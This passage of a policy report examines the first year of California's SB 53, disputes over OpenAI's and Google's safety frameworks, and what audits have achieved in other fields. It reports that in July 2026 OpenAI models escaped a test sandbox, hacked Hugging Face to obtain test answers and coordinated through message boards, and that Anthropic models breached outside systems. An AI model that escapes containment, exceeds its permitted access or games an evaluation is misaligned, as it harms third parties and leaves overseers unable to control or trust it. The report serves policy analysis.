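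The Midas Project's interpretation of the first question fits the text better, because the column listing the required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI can reply that the risk column explains why the safeguards exist, so they serve no purpose when that risk is absent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, long before the dispute, agrees with the Midas Project that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

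OpenAI's position on autonomy is harder to defend. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also described some of the model's results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the problems in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

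In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good at Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because the company could not rule out that level of capability, but did not apply the same caution to autonomy, which it also could not rule out. This objection holds even if OpenAI is right about what the table means.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally respond this way, so the response gives little indication of whether the office thought OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

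### Enforcing a promise that its author interprets

OpenAI explained what it had meant by the disputed passage in a note in the system card published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it in future versions of the framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new version and a justification when it materially modifies its framework, but contains no procedure for clarifying one. If a developer can narrow a promise by explaining what it always meant, it can avoid the public revision the law was supposed to require.

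Whether OpenAI's note was a clarification or a change depends on what the company meant in April 2025. Drafts, internal messages and earlier decisions about other models might show this, but OpenAI holds them. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. No court has decided whether to read a safety framework the same way, and a judge might be reluctant to penalize a developer for breaking an unclear rule.

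Before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework did not commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard. If a court agreed, the Midas Project's complaint would fail no matter how it read the table.

The complaint also depended on OpenAI's admission that its internal monitoring was inadequate for a formal report on misalignment safeguards. The company could have described the monitoring without admitting this. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken the law, but worried that SB 53 punishes developers for making good promises and for being honest about not keeping them. He also said he would not delay a release by even one day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars. A developer that agreed with both points would have little reason to delay its next model and some reason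 to disclose less in its system card.

Google faced a similar complaint that month. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings, Google first told the group that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

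If that inference is correct, users had the model for seven days before its safety documentation appeared. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. But Google decides whether a new version is substantially modified, just as OpenAI decided whether its model had long-range autonomy. In both cases the public learned of the problem only after the model was out, too late for a complaint to prevent the release, though one could still lead to a penalty.

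### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Several of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, got out of an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems.

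The state told the news site Mission Local that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The attack is also not known to have caused harm on the scale the Act calls catastrophic.

The closest category is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, which is reportable even if nobody is harmed. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the Act's exemption for tests that provoke deception would probably not apply to a test of hacking. But they escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. A developer could also argue that an attack on one company does not show the increased risk of catastrophe that this category requires.

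A model can therefore escape its developer's control and attack a stranger without triggering a report, although SB 53 lists evading control among the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, similarly concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

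A broader definition would not help if the developer did not notice the incident, because the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers it. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited a Reuters report in which sources said OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. In early August its staff gave more details at a security conference, including that the models had collaborated through message boards. The company later published technical reports, and an outside organisation investigated the agents' behaviour. This was far more than SB 53 required. However, Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have revealed it, so OpenAI's openness is weak evidence that it would disclose an incident no outsider had detected.

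Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had escaped from test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Two developers reported the same kind of failure within a month. Neither disclosure suggests that SB 53 prompted it, because the law has developers report even the incidents that meet its definition to a state office, not to the public.

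### Which framework applied in July

The attack revived the February dispute. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and the agents had reportedly worked for days without human direction. In July, Fortune quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, arguing that this was plainly long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026). If he was right, OpenAI's own interpretation of its framework would have required the misalignment safeguards by July.

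Experts also told Nolan that the models might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models met the definition but conceded that the phrase about severity was open to argument. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached "Critical".

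It is also unclear whether breaking this promise would have violated SB 53. On 28 May, less than two months before disclosing the attack, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under the California law. OpenAI copied the definition of Critical into the new framework almost word for word, as the third of three levels of cyber risk, but left out the promise to halt development. The framework permits continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not specify what OpenAI must do with an undeployed model if the risk is unacceptable.

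In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July, after the change, she called the same document voluntary. If courts accept the separation, then shortly before the July attack OpenAI moved the promise most relevant to it outside SB 53's duty to comply. OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack, and the new framework was also meant to meet European rules, so the timing does not show that OpenAI intended to escape this promise.

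The governance framework did mention isolation, in a passage on threats from staff: "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". This means that models run in a closed environment with limited outside access. The agents were in such an environment when they escaped. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had complied with its framework even though the measure failed, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

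### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta argues that this conduct is a public nuisance and breaks the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

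Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

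Neither news account describes a claim under SB 53 or identifies OpenAI's published framework as one of the deceptive promises. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break another statute, so Bonta could rely on SB 53 under that law, but the accounts mention only unfairness and fraud. The older laws have practical advantages for him because they do not require him to prove that OpenAI broke an ambiguous promise, and the remedies he is seeking could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fine of up to $1 million per violation.

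Even without an SB 53 claim, the state could use a framework as evidence of deception under consumer law, for example if OpenAI told the public that its models ran in secure environments while its staff knew otherwise. This use does not depend on SB 53, because the same argument would apply to a promise that OpenAI had published voluntarily.

The suit also shows how little SB 53 had revealed to the attorney general, who enforces it. Bonta says the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. His office had to use its ordinary investigative powers to seek the information, serving a subpoena in September, more than eight months after the law took effect. It says OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative.

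### What changed, and what probably caused it

The first year produced changes in text, procedures and decisions. The link to the law is clearest for the changes in text:

| Change | Level | Evidence that SB 53 caused it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Text | Strong: OpenAI gives the law as a reason | EU code of practice |
| OpenAI's rules for reviewing and updating that framework | Procedure, as OpenAI describes it | Fairly strong: they match the statute | EU code of practice |
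| OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack | Text | Weak: the state said that the law did not require a report | Hugging Face had detected the attack |
| OpenAI's pause in some research and tighter test environments | Decision | Weak | The attack itself |
| OpenAI's pause in some work on its Astra model | Decision | Weak | The attack; the voluntary framework |
| OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 | Public position | Indirect | The attack; investigations; effects on competitors |

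In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had to write about subjects that its voluntary framework had treated less fully. The new document sets out three levels of risk from losing control of a model, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. It also covers harmful manipulation of the public, but has no completed method for assessing it. OpenAI said in its announcement that the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework's approach to specific legal duties, so much of the document probably required little new analysis.

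Some of the framework's procedures clearly follow the law. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish justifications for material updates within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. Its legal department oversees updates, and board members review the material ones. OpenAI also describes an incident response plan that covers reports to the state, but the plan is broader than that and may have existed before the law. The July attack tested the plan, and it would be useful to know how quickly staff escalated the problem and whether they considered reporting it to California.

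The largest changes in conduct came after the attack. OpenAI reports that it immediately paused some research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, then raised the security standards for training and testing. It says this involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Diario TI reports that OpenAI had also expanded monitoring and slowed some training by 18 August. These measures count as changes in decisions because OpenAI gave up research time to make them.

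SB 53 required none of these measures, and the attack is enough to explain the first of them. A company whose agents have just hacked another business has strong reasons to stop similar experiments, whatever the law requires. Legal pressure may have influenced the later measures. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California attorney general Rob Bonta said that his office had been involved since the start, according to Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

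Bonta also had influence over OpenAI that did not come from SB 53. When he approved the company's restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement on safety and security, including a committee to review its models. A coalition of campaigners, whose letter the Economic Security Project publicised, was already pressing him to hold OpenAI to its commitments. An OpenAI executive who was worried about the Attorney General in August 2026 therefore had several reasons to be, besides SB 53.

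OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that a framework affected a decision. In August the company announced that this forthcoming model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work until it could introduce stronger controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause resembles the halt in development that OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework prescribes for a Critical model, though it covered only some work. The framework OpenAI wrote for SB 53 doesn't include the promise to halt, so the law deserves little direct credit. The July attack had also made the danger much harder to deny.

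None of these cases shows a developer delaying a public release because of SB 53. GPT-5.3-Codex and the updated Deep Think both came out before outsiders could check whether the developers had followed their frameworks. The law may still have caused delays that companies kept private, which this evidence would not show.

In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Both proposals address failures that the July attack revealed.

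Reports differ on how sharply OpenAI had reversed its position. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Engadget dates its opposition to 2024, when the legislature was considering Wiener's earlier bill. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor did not mention SB 53 by name. In the letter, OpenAI asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and warned about the cost of a patchwork of regulations. OpenAI moved from seeking fewer state requirements to seeking more, even if it had not formally opposed this bill.

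Asking for a stricter law does not itself change how OpenAI develops models, and the company had commercial reasons to ask. It was already paying for tighter security, and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" against smaller developers, but that the protections might be necessary. British companies that had spent money tackling forced labour similarly wanted stricter rules for everyone.

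Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks. This gave developers a reason to expect that SB 53 might not last. But in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend a model, which showed that the federal government could stop a release directly. OpenAI has described state laws as the foundation for a national standard, so its support for a stronger SB 53 may have been as much an attempt to influence future federal law as a response to California.

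The lawsuit could provide better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the company's public statements. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal records on why OpenAI considered its test environment safe, who approved the July evaluation and why the company later paused its research. References in those records to SB 53 or the company's framework would help show whether either influenced the decisions. If staff discussed only the attack, customers and competitors, the law probably had little to do with what they decided.

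## What independent audits have changed in other fields

An auditor can see records that readers of a safety framework cannot. With enough access, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's test environment before the July 2026 attack. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Audits of factories, hiring software and online platforms suggest that these yearly audits could change a great deal or almost nothing, depending on their terms.

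### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, an audit firm can stay with a factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification.

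Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test this system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around two large cities. About half of the plants kept the old rules. For the other half, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
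- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading, or back-check, from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how much those readings varied, and averaged the results across pollutants. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks, and a negative score meant the auditor reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,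 which kept the average fee at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent did in the back-checks. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Many auditors had probably not taken all the required measurements, since these plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000.

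Auditors became much more truthful under the new rules. At plants under the old rules, the share of readings auditors reported as legal, across all pollutants, was 29 percentage points higher than the share back-checks found legal. At plants under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms.

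The new-rule plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of old-rule plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution did not change significantly. The survey included plants that had not submitted an audit, which matters because about 30 per cent of plants in each group skipped their report in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason to skip it.

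However, the number of plants complying with the law did not clearly rise. The share of readings below the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants, which were far above the limit, made most of the reductions. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre. The average reading at plants that discharged without further treatment was 191, and the limit was 30.

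The dirtiest plants probably responded most because an honest report exposed mainly them to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reporting. A few extremely dirty plants raised the average for the old-rule group, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively put the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but these figures depend on rough assumptions about the harm from pollution.

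### Why the trial cannot single out one reform

Random assignment shows that the new rules together caused the improvement, but not which rule mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. Testing every combination of four reforms would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give clear answers.

The reforms also depend on each other. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can still take a bribe. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. A higher fee doesn't help if the auditor can keep the money and invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, so with the fee increase alone, inventing the readings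 would still have been more profitable.

There is some evidence for two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported at new-rule plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened at old-rule plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Auditors at old-rule plants also seem to have reported more accurately when they had recently been back-checked, even though the back-checks did not affect their pay.

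The plants audited under the old rules are at least as relevant to AI law as those under the reformed ones. The old rules required audits by certified auditors, limited how long an audit firm could keep a client and set penalties that were severe on paper, yet the reports were so unreliable that the regulator hardly used them. A law that only requires AI companies to hire an independent auditor could produce equally unreliable reports. The reforms may also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later with the same equipment, but no comparable instrument exists for catastrophic risk.

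### Who pays and who inspects in supply chains

Many modern slavery statements cite social audits, in which a private firm inspects a supplier's factory against a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, on subjects such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The number depended partly on who did the audit and who paid for it:

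| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand that buys from it | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained team member | 0.14 more |
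| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but not statistically significant |

The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain these results. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent certain auditors to worse factories. Auditors suggested that results differ between male and female auditors partly because most factory workers are women, who talk more openly to female auditors. Training in auditing skills mattered, but a graduate degree had no significant effect.

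Nobody re-inspected these factories to count the actual violations, as was done in Gujarat. A team that recorded more violations may have been more accurate, or just stricter about trivial faults. Teams recorded about 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. This drop is also hard to interpret, because factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them.

The effect of who pays the auditor looks small compared with the Gujarat results. One reason may be that a brand is not neutral either. It wants to avoid a scandal, but it may also want to keep a cheap supplier. Hess reports that some auditors described buyers who told them which workers to leave out, or who did not want them to look into subcontracting. Having the brand pay instead of the factory may only replace one interested client with another.

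Forced labour is especially easy for these audits to miss. According to Hess, auditors usually visit only the final supplier, while the abuse may occur further up the supply chain or at a subcontractor the supplier has concealed. One inspector may have six to eight hours to cover everything from wages to toxic chemicals in a factory with 1,000 workers. Managers can influence which workers the inspector meets, and victims of forced labour may fear punishment if they speak. An AI audit that covered only released models would similarly miss problems in models the developer used internally.

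Some audit failures have been extreme. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected working-conditions standard that forbade such hazards. Cases like this and the interviews that Hess cites show how audits fail, but not how often.

Audits can still be associated with better conditions. A second study by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), also based on thousands of audits from a major auditing company, found that factories improved more when auditors were highly trained and the programme took a cooperative approach, and when the factories and their buyers had more to lose from exposure. These are associations, and the same auditors recorded both the problems and the improvements.

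Buyers do not always reward improvement. In research that Hess summarises, some suppliers that passed their audit despite having more violations than before later received more orders. A factory has little reason to spend money on exceeding the pass mark if it gains nothing by doing so.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test those tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tools.

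The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

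Very few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and no central register records the decision. Some of the 373 may have used no such tool, some may have concluded that theirs was exempt, and some may have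 commissioned an audit and kept it private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law.

This is also why the unravelling argument fails here. Applicants cannot treat silence as bad news if the employer may have had nothing to report. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below that level. Consumer Reports' *New Research* suggests this is because employers with good results were more willing to publish, and lawyers may have advised those with bad results that silence was less risky than giving evidence to potential plaintiffs. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

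In interviews with 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), auditors also said they struggled to get data, partly because the law puts the duty on employers while software vendors often hold what an auditor needs. They disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Several auditors with published reports declined to take part, so the interviews are better evidence that these problems existed than of how common they were.

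The city's rules also left auditors to decide much of the method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they had to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who asks for less data can do the job more cheaply, which is an advantage when the client chooses the auditor.

Enforcement corrected little of this. The city department responsible relied on complaints, but applicants seldom knew enough to file one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

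Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination. There is no baseline for the employers that published nothing, and those that did publish were probably not typical. An AI developer would find it harder to avoid an audit under the Illinois law, because that law sets numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue. The developer could still have some of the same discretion inside the audit. For example, it could decide that a model had not reached the capability level at which a safeguard applies. OpenAI made that kind of judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex.

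### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is closer to a safety framework than New York's law, because it covers broad risks that are hard to measure. Very large platforms and search engines must assess each year how their services might cause systemic harm, including harm to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce it. Each company then pays an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act.

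The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and to include specific recommendations and a timetable with anything other than "positive" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), the platform must then correct the deficiencies, document what it did in a further report and undergo another evaluation. Platforms must also keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request, so the Commission can re-examine the assessments.

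The weak point of these audits is the standard for judging risk. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing effects on fundamental rights, reports that frameworks for assessing systemic risk under the Act are still missing. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform produced a risk assessment on time and covered the required topics. It is much harder to judge whether the platform was right that its recommendation system poses little danger to teenagers' mental health, for example. Without an agreed method, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a platform would have good reason to prefer the more favourable one.

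A "positive" audit opinion is limited evidence that a platform is safer. It might mean that the platform found and reduced its main risks, or that it followed a reasonable process that missed them.

### Conditions for a useful audit

The same five conditions separate the useful audits from the weak ones:

| Audit system | Who chooses and pays | Standard fixed in advance | How the auditor gets evidence | Re-checks | After a bad result |
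|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Yes, numerical limits | Own measurements, often not taken | Little oversight | Fines or closure possible, but the regulator distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment, central fund | Yes, the same limits | Own measurements | 20% of readings | Same penalties, with more reliable reports |
| Supplier factories | Usually the brand chooses; brand or supplier pays | Yes, a code of conduct | Site visit and interviews | Not routine | The brand may drop the supplier |
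| Local Law 144 | The employer | A formula, but no pass mark | Hiring data from the employer or vendor | None required | Publication only |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Legal duties, but no settled method for systemic risk | Tests and documents | The Commission can request documents | Recommendations, correction and re-evaluation |

Independence from the client has the best support, although the Gujarat trial tested it only alongside other reforms. Research on credit ratings cited by Duflo and colleagues also supports it. Ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated and an agency paid by investors differed most where the first agency seemed to have the most business at stake. A weaker remedy is to make clients change auditors regularly. Short and colleagues note that California requires companies to switch every six years to a new firm to verify their greenhouse gas emissions.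 But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because a lenient firm that loses one client can find another.

Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors who can quickly learn the job. Dozens of firms audited the Gujarat plants. When auditors need months to understand a client's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year.

A standard has to be specific enough that a company can fail it. Auditors in Gujarat could falsely report that a plant met the limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but back-checks could prove them wrong. If a developer promises only "appropriate testing", an auditor could approve almost anything without lying.

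Auditors also need to gather evidence themselves, because an auditor who only reads a company's test reports will not notice if the company designed a test badly or described it selectively. Access to AI developers has so far been limited. For example, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the outside investigators of the July attack could not query the main model involved.

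Penalties for a failed audit give a company a reason to change, but also a reason to corrupt the audit. If a bad report would cost a company $1 million, it would gain by paying the auditor anything up to that amount for a good one. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five and always detects a false report, refusing the bribe is more profitable for the auditor only if getting caught would lose it more than $5 million in future business. If the company's penalty rises to $10 million, that threshold rises to $50 million, which is more than a small audit firm has to lose. A legislature that increases the penalties for a failed audit therefore needs to increase the re-checking too, or take the choice of auditor away from the company.

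## How a safety framework could be audited

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its safety framework says. An adequacy audit checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. A developer can pass one and fail the other. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a compliance auditor might have found that OpenAI kept its promise to run models in sandboxes. An adequacy auditor would have asked whether the sandboxes were strong enough to contain its most capable models.

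Lawmakers have mostly chosen audits of compliance. The Illinois audits will cover compliance with the developer's framework, according to the National Law Review. California's new auditing law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill described state-designated auditors as "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. Under the final law, designated auditors must still show expertise in assessing AI risks, but the definition of an audit does not require them to use it.

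One reason for this choice is that a compliance auditor can compare conduct with a text, but there is no agreed standard for adequacy. The closest thing to an adequacy audit so far is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that were not in the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report.

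### Auditing one promise step by step

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. According to Zhu, the company commits to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. This promise is unusually easy to check, and the steps below show how an auditor could test it.

The auditor first has to establish which text applied on each day of the audit period. This would require the effective dates and text of all four versions of the framework, including the three that Anthropic has withdrawn from its website. A version number is not enough to identify a text. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with reworded ones under the same label or web address. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would let the auditor and the company confirm later that they had read the same document.

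The auditor would next list every commitment in the text. Zhu coded twelve revisions into 710 entries, or about 59 per revision, so a full audit would check dozens of promises. A single sentence can also contain several promises. For example, Anthropic could break its changelog promise by publishing no changelog entry, by leaving out the reason, or by providing either one too late.

The auditor then turns the promise into a test of whether a public entry identified each material update and gave a reason for it within 30 days of the update taking effect. The first difficulty is that SB 53 does not define a material modification. An auditor could use Zhu's six-part definition, but Anthropic could reply that it never promised to use it. "Justification" is vague too, since a reason such as Anthropic's "evolving threat models" would fit almost any change.

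The auditor should settle these meanings in writing before looking at the evidence, and publish them with the results. Otherwise the developer can wait for the evidence and then choose the interpretation it has satisfied.

Some promises fail at this step because they are too vague to test. According to the same framework, security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". On that wording alone, an auditor who found one test in two years could not tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise, so the accurate result is "untestable". Auditors should report how many promises fall into this category, because counting them as passes would reward vague drafting.

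The useful evidence for the changelog promise is the four texts, the drafting history, records of who approved each version, and any notes on changes Anthropic judged immaterial. An Internet Archive copy is better evidence of a publication date than a company's own statement, because the company does not control the copy. The auditor should compare the texts before reading the changelog, since an auditor who starts with the changelog will see only the changes Anthropic chose to list.

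Four versions mean only three revisions, so the auditor could check every changed passage. Checking promises about frequent decisions, such as testing each model before staff use it, requires a sample. Suppose a developer broke such a promise in 5 per cent of cases. A random sample of 20 would include at least one breach 64 per cent of the time, and raising that to 95 per cent would take a sample of 59. The auditor must also draw the sample from a complete list of decisions, because if the developer picks the cases, the auditor can infer little about the rest.

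To test the changelog promise, an auditor would have to decide whether each change was material, look for it in the changelog and check whether the entry met the deadline. Suppose Anthropic raised a danger threshold on 1 March and published an entry on 20 March that mentioned only "clarified definitions". The entry would meet the deadline, but the auditor would have to decide whether it identified the change. Two people should make these judgements separately, since Zhu's AI coders agreed much less on whether a change was announced than on whether it was material.

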